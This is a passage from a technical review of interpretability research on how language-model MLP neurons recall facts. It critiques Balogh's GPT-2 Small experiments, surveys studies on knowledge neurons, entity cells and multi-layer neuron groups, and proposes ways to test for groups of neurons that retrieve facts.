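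Balogh's results fit this explanation only loosely. The best category is historical events, where one success is the token "16" after a prompt ending in "London occurred in", presumably about the Great Fire of 1666. The date of a fire is as arbitrary as the name of a capital, though this prompt could also count as constrained because only a few number tokens can begin a year. Another success is "Tor", the first piece of "Torvalds", after "created by Linus". That prompt is constrained only for a model that has learned which surname follows "Linus", which is itself a stored association. Balogh did not measure constraint separately from success, so he cannot rule out that the layer retrieves some associations and not others.

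The median rank is also hard to interpret. A median of 1,905 puts the typical answer in the top 4 percent of the vocabulary, whereas random ranking would give a median of about 25,000. The neurons might carry partial information about the answers, or they might rank common words highly, and many of the answers are common words. Ranking each answer on prompts where it is wrong, such as "Paris" after a prompt about Italy, would distinguish these possibilities, but Balogh does not report this comparison.

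Some ranks are low enough to suggest suppression. The summed output ranked "German" 45,848th for the language of Germany and "Japan" 48,186th for a prompt about food, below at least nine tenths of the vocabulary. If the layer contributed nothing about these answers, we would not expect them to rank so near the bottom. For capitals, this agrees with Lv and colleagues, who found suppression in the same layer and modelled it with one fixed vector for all countries. If the layer suppresses "Rome" as much as "Paris" on the France prompt, we can't tell from the low rank of "Paris" whether the layer can distinguish the two.

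### Which combinations the test covers

Adding neurons one at a time, in order from longest output to shortest, creates a nested series of groups that ends with all of them. This already tests combinations, including much larger groups than a search through pairs or triples could reach. But it covers at most about 3,040 of the roughly 10^915 possible groups per prompt.

These groups are also a poor sample, because each one contains all the groups before it. In the earlier invented example, neurons A, B and C together rank "Paris" first, and neuron G subtracts 6 from "Paris". If G has the longest output vector, it enters the sum first and every group includes it. The tested groups are then G, G + A, G + A + B and all four neurons, and none of them ranks "Paris" first. The test never includes A + B + C, which would pass. Ordering neurons by how much they support the answer over a rival would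 produce different groups.

The size of a neuron's output may be a poor guide to its relevance. Balogh tried to reproduce the best-known experiments on knowledge neurons, which used another model. In those experiments, neurons picked by the size of their activation had almost no effect on factual answers. Balogh's ranking also takes the length of the output vector into account, but a long output can still have little to do with the answer, as with this layer's entropy neurons.

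Leaving out the 27 named neurons restricts the test further. Balogh describes ten of them as suppressing wrong candidates, and a group might need one of these to push "Rome" below "Paris". But leaving out the five neurons that push towards function words should improve the answer's rank. The net effect on his results is unknown.

Balogh also does not state whether a reported rank is the best rank the answer reached as neurons were added or its rank after the last neuron. If it is the final rank, the figures describe only one large group, the full set of unnamed neurons. On either reading, the sum of all the unnamed neurons did not put the answer in the top ten on at least 142 of the 160 prompts. This is good evidence that, on most of these prompts, the output of nearly the whole layer does not identify the answer by itself.

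### Why the MLP's output need not name the answer

An MLP output that ranks the answer low on its own can still move the answer ahead of a rival once the model adds that output to the residual stream, as with the second-to-last MLP that Lv and colleagues studied. Ranking the output apart from the stream is therefore a demanding test of retrieval. Suppose the stream gives "Rome" a score of 10, "Paris" 9 and every other token 0. The MLP adds 1 to "Paris", subtracts 1 from "Rome" and adds 2 to 6,091 unrelated tokens. Ranked alone, its output puts "Paris" 6,092nd, the same rank Balogh found. The final scores are 10 for "Paris", 9 for "Rome" and 2 for the unrelated tokens, so the MLP has changed the model's answer from wrong to right.

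Such a pattern is plausible in a last layer, because Gurnee and colleagues found that late MLP layers suppress tokens as well as promote them. Suppressing "Rome" may determine the answer, but it improves the rank of "Paris" in the MLP's own output by at most one place.

The criterion is also too lenient, since an MLP that merely amplifies an answer can rank it first. Distinguishing amplification from retrieval would require the stream's rank for each answer just before the MLP, but Balogh's table gives only the complete model's rank. His appendix does describe a few prompts layer by layer. On the prompt about the speed of light, "second" reaches first place only at the last layer, and the summed output of that layer's MLP neurons also ranks "second" first. This is the best candidate for retrieval by the last MLP among the prompts he describes, but it is not conclusive, because the last layer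 also contains attention and "second" may have been a close runner-up before it. A useful check would be to change the prompt to "The speed limit is 100 km per". If the same neurons still favour "second" over "hour", they are responding to the units rather than retrieving a fact about light.

In another test, Balogh kept the stream entering the MLP and added the named neurons to it group by group, then the unnamed ones. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the stream already predicted "moon". The Core neurons shifted the prediction to "the", and adding the unnamed neurons brought it back to "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Together, the unnamed neurons can restore a right answer that other neurons in the layer have displaced. They could do this without storing anything about the moon, just by cancelling the push towards "the". Comparing the predictions for "moon"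 and "planet" before and after adding the unnamed neurons would show whether they also favour the right destination.

Balogh says attention supplies "moon" to the residual stream. But in his layer-by-layer account, on what appears to be the same prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the second-to-last MLP. The stream entering the last MLP contains the outputs of eleven earlier MLPs as well as those of attention, so an answer found there did not necessarily come from attention.

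Whether the last MLP helps or harms predictions on ordinary text depends on the measure. *Darkness Visible* reports that the MLP raises the average probability of the correct next token by 18.7 points when none of the seven consensus neurons is active, and lowers it by 2.0 points when all seven are. Balogh concludes that the MLP is counterproductive on the most predictable text. But on the tokens where all seven are active, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, a net gain in accuracy of about five percentage points. In the earlier paper, removing the MLP at such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1 percent.

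These results are compatible because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. If the MLP changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.05, their average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity drops by more than half. Balogh describes the outputs of the 3,072 neurons as approximately cancelling on predictable text and calls what remains noise. The rise in perplexity when the layer is removed is evidence against calling it noise, even if much of the output cancels.

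### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Balogh's other evidence concerns "knowledge neurons", a term from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of it. To score a neuron, they gradually increase its activation from zero to its real value h_i and add up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds along the way. If P(v) is that probability when the neuron's activation is v, the score is

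Attr_i = h_i ∫₀¹ P′(αh_i) dα

This method is called integrated gradients. If the other neurons stay fixed, the integral equals Attr_i = P(h_i) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. The formula therefore ranks neurons by their individual effects, and a neuron whose function many others share will score low. A variant scales all of a layer's activations together, and its scores add up to the effect of zeroing all of them. Balogh does not specify which version he used.

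After scoring the neurons, Dai and colleagues discard those with low scores and keep the ones that recur across different wordings of the same fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a much larger relative of GPT-2 Small. The coarse selection left about 1,000 neurons and the fine selection about ten or fewer.

In BERT, zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen only by the size of their activation lowered it by 1.47 percent. Because each intervention changed several neurons at once, these results are evidence about small groups. Dai and colleagues caution that when a relation's neurons are more widely distributed, one has to manipulate more of them to control the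 answer. So if changing a handful of neurons didn't change an answer, that would not show that the model stores the fact outside its MLPs.

### The attempt to find them in GPT-2 Small

Balogh applied the attribution method to the last MLP on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. He does not mention comparing different wordings. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among his 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. He concedes that this comparison exaggerates the overlap, since the method selects influential neurons and the named ones are influential by definition. He puts more weight on the same neurons recurring across prompts. Eight of the named neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, but a neuron that stored "Paris" should not also rank high for "Jupiter".

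That argument is reasonable for those eight neurons, but it does not cover the other 12 or 13 on each list, which came from the unnamed neurons. Balogh does not report whether these 12 or 13 differ from fact to fact, as neurons that store particular facts would.

When Balogh zeroed all 20 neurons, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in BERT. His explanation is that these neurons push predictions towards function words, so removing them makes the right answer more likely. He explains in the same way why removing his 20 exception-handling neurons makes predictions worse on ordinary text, where function words are often correct.

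If his explanation is right, the increase is weak evidence about fact retrieval, because making "the" less likely raises the probability of both "Rome" and "Paris". Some of the increase may also come from the final normalisation, since at least one of the eight recurring neurons is an entropy neuron. The margin between "Paris" and "Rome" would be a better measure than the probability of "Paris". The knockout also tests only one set of neurons per prompt, so it cannot show what other groups in the layer do.

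The same kind of ablation has worked as expected on grammar in GPT-2. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), suppressing neurons that the method linked to singular verbs clearly lowered the probability of singular verbs and barely changed that of plural verbs. The effect was weaker in LLaMA-2, a larger model in which each neuron matters less. Choosing between "is" and "are" differs from recalling a capital, but the result makes it less likely that the method fails in GPT-2 altogether. Balogh's result may be specific to facts, to the last layer, or to his choice of the top 20.

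Balogh also tried to move facts between prompts. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into the other's. The source country's capital did not transfer in any of the five pairs, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He treats this experiment as illustrative because it has only five cases. The measure is also insensitive when the starting probability is small. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.01 percent on the France prompt, raising its logit by 1 would nearly triple that to about 0.027 percent, yet the change would still be below 0.02 points. Also, if the top 20 are largely neurons that appear for every fact, the transplant carried little that was specific to a country. Copying all 3,072 activations and recording the margin would test the whole layer.

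Ablating attention heads did lower the answer's probability, by 1.4 points, and Balogh infers that knowledge arrives through attention. The result shows at most that attention delivers the information. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions, and an earlier MLP may have put it there.

### How far the paper's own account goes

*Darkness Visible* reports the accumulation test in a section titled "The MLP Does Not Retrieve Facts", but the section's text makes a weaker claim. Balogh describes the layer's work as "primarily amplification rather than independent retrieval" and grants it "a limited retrieval capacity" on constrained prompts. He is also inconsistent about the unnamed neurons. He calls them an opaque database and writes that they encode distributed knowledge, but in his conclusion he says they only adjust knowledge already in the stream. If they do encode knowledge,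 a group of them might well retrieve a fact that no single neuron does.

He acknowledges that his method describes neurons individually and that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into patterns shared by many neurons, might find more structure. He also lists as limitations that he used only one model and one kind of text. In the earlier paper, he had looked for the consensus pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large and had not clearly found it. But that check was weak because he used the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and those numbers refer to unrelated neurons in a separately trained model.

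Balogh accepts earlier evidence that middle-layer MLPs promote correct attributes during factual recall, and he reconciles it with his own results by arguing that the last layer receives a nearly finished prediction. On this account, "the MLP" in his title means only the last of twelve, which is the broadest restriction on his claim. He nevertheless extends the conclusion to the editing method of Meng and colleagues, proposing that changing MLP weights alters routing decisions instead of stored facts. Their method edits middle-layer MLP weights at the position of the subject, and none of his experiments on facts intervenes there.

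## Choosing the layer and token position: where groups of neurons have been found to recall facts

The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small can influence the word predicted after "The capital of France is" only through its output at "is". No attention layer follows it, so nothing it adds to the residual stream at "France" can reach another position. Any of the eleven earlier MLP layers could add information about Paris at "France", and a later attention layer could copy it to "is". Balogh's experiments on the last MLP layer don't test this route, and most of the neuron groups that researchers have linked to factual recall are in earlier layers.

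Moving the test to "France" also means that the neurons being tested have no direct effect on the logits at "is", because those logits depend directly only on the stream at "is". An experimenter can instead measure the neurons' total effect on the logits, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read out what the stream at "France" contains.

### Recall at the subject's name

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The experimenter damages the model's representation of the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores one internal state at a time from an undamaged run. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state carried information the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up the fact at the last token of the subject's name, and that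 attention in the upper layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

As Chughtai and colleagues summarise it, a later study by Geva and colleagues, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), divides recall into three steps. First, MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject. Information about the relation, such as "country of", then reaches the last token. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the relation comes after the subject, so the MLPs' output at "Colosseum" is the same whether the prompt continues with "country of" or "city of". On this account, the MLPs supply "Italy" along with many other attributes of the Colosseum, and the attention heads select "Italy" from among them.

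Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing MLP weights in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. Chughtai and colleagues cite two later findings that weaken this inference. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where an edit works best may not be where the fact is stored. An edit may also work by adding a new association "loud" enough to override the old one. For example, writing "Rome" into the residual stream at the "France" token could change the answer from any layer that later attention heads read, whichever layer "Paris" came from. Ablation and patching are better evidence of where a group is, since they intervene on computation the model already performs.

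### From an athlete's name to a sport

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to follow the enrichment step neuron by neuron in its *Fact Finding* posts of December 2023. The team studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. It reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers, layers 2 to 6, at the last token of the athlete's name. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. After layer 6, a linear readout picked one of the three sports.

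This reduced model was right for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes. First names and surnames only weakly predict a sport, so most of this accuracy must come from memorised associations. The output changes with the athlete, and only MLPs act between the names and the readout. By the definition of retrieval used so far, this is good evidence that a group of MLP neurons retrieves facts, though the group is very large, at roughly 50,000 neurons.

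The team then asked what the individual neurons do. The lookup has to combine the two names, since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball but nothing follows from this about someone called Michael Duncan. A linear function f of the summed names cannot make that distinction, because

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If f gives both real players a score of 1, the scores of the two mixed names must also average 1. A neuron's nonlinear function can solve this problem. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, is active only when both names are present.

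The simplest hypothesis, which the team called single-step detokenization, was that many neurons each recognise combinations of names in this way, and each writes every known fact about the person at once. These neurons would work in parallel, so one could study them separately. The alternative, "hash and lookup", was that early layers scramble each pair of names into a vector nearly orthogonal to the vector for any other pair, and later layers map these vectors to sports. One could then understand a later neuron only together with the earlier neurons that feed it.

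Three experiments gave evidence against the parallel version. In one, the team cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers while leaving each layer's output to later attention heads intact. Performance fell, most of all when the cut connection started from MLP 2. Loss changed much more than accuracy, as expected if many components push the same answer over a threshold.

Another experiment used nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan. The team replaced each neuron's activation in MLPs 2 to 6 with its mean, one neuron at a time, at the token "Jordan". If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between neurons' effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA and a year he played in the Olympics. The team warned that self-repair might distort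 such results.

The remaining experiment measured where the two names were combined. It used the same inclusion-and-exclusion formula as the interaction between two neurons, but applied it to the two halves of a name. If E is a neuron's activation, its non-linear excess for Michael Jordan is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Keith Jordan) − E(Michael Smith) + E(Keith Smith)

The excess is zero if the neuron responds to each name separately and positive if it responds to the combination. The team examined neurons whose output directly affects an attention head that extracts the sport. The neuron's own GELU typically produced only about 23 percent of the excess, so most of the combination was already present in its input. The team made many subjective choices in this analysis and advised against relying on it too heavily. If the analysis is right, the neurons that write the sport depend on earlier neurons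 that identify the athlete, and a search confined to one layer would find only part of the group.

The hash-and-lookup hypothesis did only somewhat better. Its strict form predicts that the early layers contain no information about the sport, but a probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, a difference that pure scrambling would not produce. In the hypothesis's favour, most MLP outputs were 60 to 70 percent of the way to removing the additive structure of the names. The team considered a partial version plausible but extremely hard to falsify, and concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

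It did find one neuron with a clear role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in about 89 percent of random pairings. Replacing its activation with the mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85 to 75 percent. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57 percent. The right answer was still more likely than not in a typical case, so other components must supply much of the evidence for baseball.

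To check whether this neuron merely amplified a baseball signal already in the stream, the team also removed three directions associated with baseball from the neuron's input vector. The neuron still gave the baseball player the higher activation in 83 percent of pairings, so it did more than amplify those three directions. An earlier layer could still have represented baseball in some other direction, and the same difficulty arises when looking for "Paris" in the middle of a model.

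### The same model at the last token

Chughtai and colleagues studied the same model at the other end of the prompt, where the answer appears. They split each attention head's direct contribution to the right answer by the token the information came from. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed over ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. These three kinds of head and the MLPs were the four mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer.

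Subject heads extracted facts about the subject even when the prompt was about a different fact. One still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads, by contrast, promoted much the same answers whatever the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads carried little information about the subject.

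The MLPs at the last token resembled relation heads. Their summed output promoted some sports more than others, but the preference was nearly the same for every athlete, so it fails the requirement that the preferred answer change with the subject. In the same model, MLPs 2 to 6 meet this requirement a few tokens earlier, where they retrieve the athlete's sport at the end of the name. A researcher who tested only the last token could wrongly conclude that Pythia-2.8b's MLPs don't retrieve facts. The subject heads may only copy the sport from the end of the name.

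### Groups spread over many layers

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons without restricting the search to one layer. They studied LLaMA2-7b and a twelve-layer GPT-2, the size that Balogh used. They were looking for "degenerate knowledge neurons", their term for separate sets of neurons that can each support the same fact while also serving other facts.

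Chen and colleagues began with neurons that an attribution method linked to a fact and grouped them by the strength of their connections. They defined the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers as 1/|weight|, so neurons joined by a large weight were close. Neurons in non-adjacent layers could connect through others in between. They then kept the clusters that stayed together over a wide range of distance thresholds and could support the answer by themselves. Their measure never links two neurons in the same layer directly, so every cluster of two or more neurons includes at least two layers.

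To test for redundancy, they suppressed a fact's clusters one after another. The probability of the answer fell by less than 20 percent as long as one cluster remained, but by roughly 40 to 60 percent once all were suppressed. This jump is hard to explain if the clusters' effects simply add. If five clusters each added the same amount to the logit of an unlikely answer, and removing four lowered its probability by 20 percent, removing all five should lower it by about 24 percent.

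The pattern arises partly because Chen and colleagues kept only clusters that could support the answer by themselves. They also measured the answer's probability without comparing it with that of a rival answer, such as another capital. Still, the result is relevant to the GPT-2 Small dispute because the clusters were concentrated in the intermediate and final layers. Some late neurons may help recall facts as part of groups that extend beyond the last MLP, and Balogh's experiments could not have found such groups.

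Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, turned off much larger groups of neurons in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of twelve relations, such as a company's chief executive, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts, and set the top 3,000 to zero. For most relations, this clearly reduced accuracy on 50 facts not used to choose the neurons, while turning off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

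Some of their units are not neurons in the sense used here. Llama-2 has gated MLPs, and Liu and colleagues counted the two readings that make up an activation as separate units. They also counted each coordinate of the layer's output, which is a sum over all the layer's neurons. Zeroing one of these coordinates removes a small part of every neuron's output, so their group sizes cannot be compared directly with those in other studies.

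One of their experiments shows a strong joint effect. It used the 103 facts across the twelve relations that the smaller model still answered correctly with the top 1,000 units off but got wrong with the top 3,000 off. When they turned off only the 2,000 additional units, the model got 25 of these facts wrong. The other 78 failed only when both sets were off. The two sets could be redundant, but their effects could also simply add up, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. If the right answer leads by 3 and each set contributes 2 to that lead, the model still answers correctly without either set but fails without both. Recording the size of the lead would distinguish the two explanations.

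The groups also do not seem to store individual facts. Liu and colleagues found the units using facts that shared no subjects with the 50 test facts for the same relation. Units selected on other companies can hardly contain the link between Nvidia and Jensen Huang. More likely, they help the model recognise that the prompt is about a chief executive, much as relation heads promote a class of answers. Turning them off would then prevent recall while leaving the stored association intact. Some groups also interfered with other relations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, turning off the units for any of five other relations improved accuracy on people's mothers.

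Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, came closer to separating the relation from the particular fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they used a gradient-based method to select 257 neurons, then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted those by hand into six clusters.

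They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if the cluster determined the state but did not affect the request for a capital. The cluster had two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21, so a search within any single layer would have missed the pair. Changing the activations of five of the six clusters changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted their supposed roles, but changing those of the "state" cluster did not change it.

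This evidence comes from one question, with clusters chosen by hand and a factor chosen for each cluster. A negative factor also reverses a neuron's output, a stronger change than removing it. Arora and colleagues used stricter tests on grammar. In one test they set every neuron outside a selected group to its mean, and in the other they set every neuron inside the group to its mean. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and little of it remained without them. Running both tests on a group for "Dallas" would show how much of the answer the group accounts for.

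Changing the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron helps determine what kind of answer the model gives. Since it does this for many states, it does not need to store any particular capital.

### Entities with a neuron of their own

Single neurons do better in Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity, in seven models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where they tested 200 popular entities. For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's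 average on 399 general prompts, and scored the neuron by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score is high for neurons that respond to the entity strongly and about equally in every prompt. For 99 percent of the entities, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the name "Paris" in different languages also led to a single neuron.

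To see whether the model depended on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors down to −3. At −3, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the neuron passed their test for a selective effect. Multiplying by −3 changes the activation four times as much as removing the neuron does, so these results do not show how much recall would fall without it.

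They also tested whether one neuron could stand in for an entity's name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave the layer at "X" its average state for entities, set the chosen neuron to its value for Obama, and checked whether the right answer was among the five most likely tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, the average state alone succeeded 1.8 percent of the time. Adding the right neuron raised this to 63.3 percent, while adding another entity's neuron left it at 1.8 percent. Using the top five neurons helped with only one more entity, raising the total from 41 to 42 out of 79.

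The result from Yona and colleagues is a counterexample to the idea that single neurons never have large, specific effects on factual recall. It is weaker evidence that other neurons are unnecessary. They multiplied the neuron's deviation from its average by up to 200 and chose the best factor separately for each entity. At many times its usual strength, one neuron may produce an effect that normally comes from a group acting together.

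Some of the cells are also less specific than the name suggests. In the list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same best neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Such a neuron might respond to part of a name or to associations the two entities share. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which makes the choice of neuron less stable.

Far fewer neurons passed the tests in models other than Qwen2.5. The table counts entities out of 200, and the injection column allows up to five neurons per entity.

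| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 best neurons were unchanged and 123 passed the suppression test. That model started from the base model's weights, so this is not an independent replication. Qwen3-8B also had its best neurons in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall for the control entity. Models may therefore differ considerably in their ability to recall facts through single neurons.

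Even in Qwen2.5, the facts about an entity may be stored outside its entity cell. Yona and colleagues describe these cells as giving access to distributed circuits that supply the facts. For example, a neuron in layer 2 could identify Obama, and hundreds of later neurons could then produce "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Changing the layer 2 neuron would disrupt every answer about him, even though the later neurons hold the associations. Searching only for groups of neurons that promote "Michelle" could therefore miss the entity cell, and ablating one neuron at a time could detect that cell without revealing the later group.

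### Whether the facts are in MLPs or attention

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* rejects the idea that MLPs store knowledge. Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron method to the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the nouns that follow. In BERT, one neuron stood out for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Since the method finds neurons for grammar as readily as for facts, they argue that it detects "token expression patterns" in general. Suppressing the neurons also shifted probabilities more often than it changed the model's top prediction.

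Finding a few influential neurons does not show that they contain knowledge. But a memory that holds grammatical patterns could also hold facts, so finding such patterns does not by itself count against retrieval. The test should check whether the group's output changes from "Paris" to "Rome" when the country changes from France to Italy, because a neuron for plural nouns could not produce that change.

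Their other argument concerns edits to MLP weights. If a model has learned that the capital of Canada is now Rome, it should complete the reversed statement correctly and handle synonyms. Models edited with the method of Meng and colleagues did neither. This is strong evidence that the edits do not change a fact in the way a person would understand it. It is less relevant to retrieval as defined here, which requires only that the model get from the country to the capital. Chughtai and colleagues expect such associations to work in one direction, because the mechanism that extracts B from A does not extract A from B.

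Niu and colleagues also found that the division of work between MLPs and attention was less regular than Meng and colleagues had proposed, and they recommend studying attention more closely. The athlete experiments support a mixed account in which early attention heads bring the first name to the surname, MLPs look up the sport, and later heads carry it to the end of the prompt. Removing either the early or the later heads would therefore prevent the model from giving the correct answer, even if every link between an athlete and a sport were in the MLPs.

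This division may not hold for capitals. "France" is one token, so the model does not need to combine two names to identify the country. An attention head multiplies the stream at "France" by a fixed matrix, which could itself turn a representation of France into one of Paris. Chughtai and colleagues describe a head that extracts several kinds of facts about countries, including cities and currencies. To find out where the association is, one could exchange the MLP outputs at "France" and "Italy" while keeping the attention weights and all other inputs fixed. If the answer changed to "Rome", the MLPs would be supplying information that distinguishes the two countries. The experimenter would still have to check whether that information already represented the capital, or represented only the country and was turned into the capital by a later head.

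### What to decide before the test

The relevant layers differ between studies. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the lookup of sports took place in MLPs 2 to 6. Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were almost all in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Both ranges end about a fifth of the way through the model, which would correspond to the first two or three MLPs of GPT-2 Small. Liu and colleagues found most of their relation units in the middle layers. A tester should choose a range of layers before seeing the results and allow groups to include neurons from more than one layer in that range. Testing every layer and reporting only the best result would make it more likely that the result was due to chance.

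The obvious token positions to test are the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt. They need separate tests because neurons at the subject might identify an entity or look up its attributes, while neurons at the end of the prompt might select or amplify an answer. Liu and colleagues chose their units by averaging activations over all tokens, so their results cannot separate these roles. Yona and colleagues chose neurons at the end of the name but suppressed them at every position, which leaves some doubt about where the effect arises.

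The facts should be ones the model can already recall, because otherwise ablating neurons cannot make it lose them. For capitals, this could mean that the model ranks the right capital above the others in the set, even if it gives "the" or "a" a higher probability than any capital. The set should also include several questions about each subject and several subjects for each question. The effects of an ablation at the right strength should then depend on what the group of neurons does.

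| What the group does | Capital of France | Language of France | Capital of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies France | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| Recognises a question about capitals | Worse | Unchanged | Worse |
| Links France to Paris | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Entity cells were easier to find for popular entities. Liu and colleagues found that facts the model could still recall after relation units were removed tended to appear in more documents of an open text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. A test restricted to famous names might therefore overestimate both how common single-neuron effects are and how many neurons must be removed to make a typical answer fail.

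The wording of a prompt affects what an MLP can retrieve at the subject token. In "The capital of France is", the model has already read "capital" when it reaches "France", so an MLP there could respond to the combination. In "France's capital is", "France" comes first, so an MLP there can only supply information about the country that doesn't depend on the question. Averaging the two wordings could hide a group that retrieves the fact in only one of them. A reversed question such as "Paris is the capital of" tests a different association and should not count as a paraphrase.

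Some wordings should be held out for the final test and not used to choose the group. Holding out other facts, as Liu and colleagues did, works for neurons that recognise a relation, but not for neurons that store a particular association. A group that links France to Paris need not contain the capital of Peru, but it should still favour "Paris" over "Rome" when the question about France is reworded.

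## Searching for a subset whose summed output names the right answer

Searching for a group of neurons takes the least computation in the last MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. There, one run of the model gives every neuron's direct contributions, and a researcher can evaluate any group by adding up the contributions of its neurons. In earlier layers, evaluating each group requires a new run of the model.

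### From ordered lists to greedy search

The simplest search puts the neurons in some order and adds their outputs one by one. Balogh ordered them by the length of their output, which doesn't depend on the answer. Ordering them by their contribution to the right answer, "Paris", can still favor neurons that contribute more to a wrong one. A neuron that adds 5 to "Paris" and 8 to "Rome" would enter the sum early, even though it lowers "Paris" by 3 relative to "Rome".

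The opposite mistake is also possible. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes two tokens whose vectors point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other. Any output in that direction favours the token with the longer vector. The other token comes first only if the output points the opposite way, for example when it scores −1 and the longer one scores −2. A neuron that lowers the logit of "Paris" may therefore help to put "Paris" first, but a search that adds neurons in order of their contribution to "Paris" would add that neuron last.

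Ordering neurons by their lead over a rival avoids both mistakes. If "Rome" is the only rival, no search is needed, because the best group consists of every neuron that adds more to "Paris" than to "Rome". Each of those neurons also passes alone, and no group can pass unless at least one of its neurons does. Cooperation like that of neurons A, B and C therefore requires at least two rivals. GPT-2 has 50,256 rivals to each answer, and a neuron that helps against one may hurt against another.

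At each step, a greedy search adds the neuron that most improves the answer's smallest margin over any rival. This can fail at the first step. For neurons A, B and C, the empty group has a margin of 0, and adding any one neuron lowers it to −1, so the search stops before reaching the pairs that work. Starting from all three and removing neurons would succeed here but can fail in other cases. Adding up the contributions is enough to confirm any group the search finds, but a group may still exist when the search finds none.

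### An exact test

A different calculation can prove that no group exists. The derivation that follows is this reference's own, not a method from the literature. For the answer t and each rival v, write neuron i's contribution to the margin as

d_iv = c_i(t) − c_i(v)

Give each neuron a weight m_i, which is 1 if the neuron is in the group and 0 if it is not. The group's margin over v is Σ_i m_i d_iv, and the group ranks t first if this sum is positive for every rival. Now also allow fractional weights between 0 and 1, and look for the weights that make the smallest margin as large as possible:

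V = max over m of min over v of Σ_i m_i d_iv

This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Setting all weights to 0 gives a margin of 0, so V is never negative.

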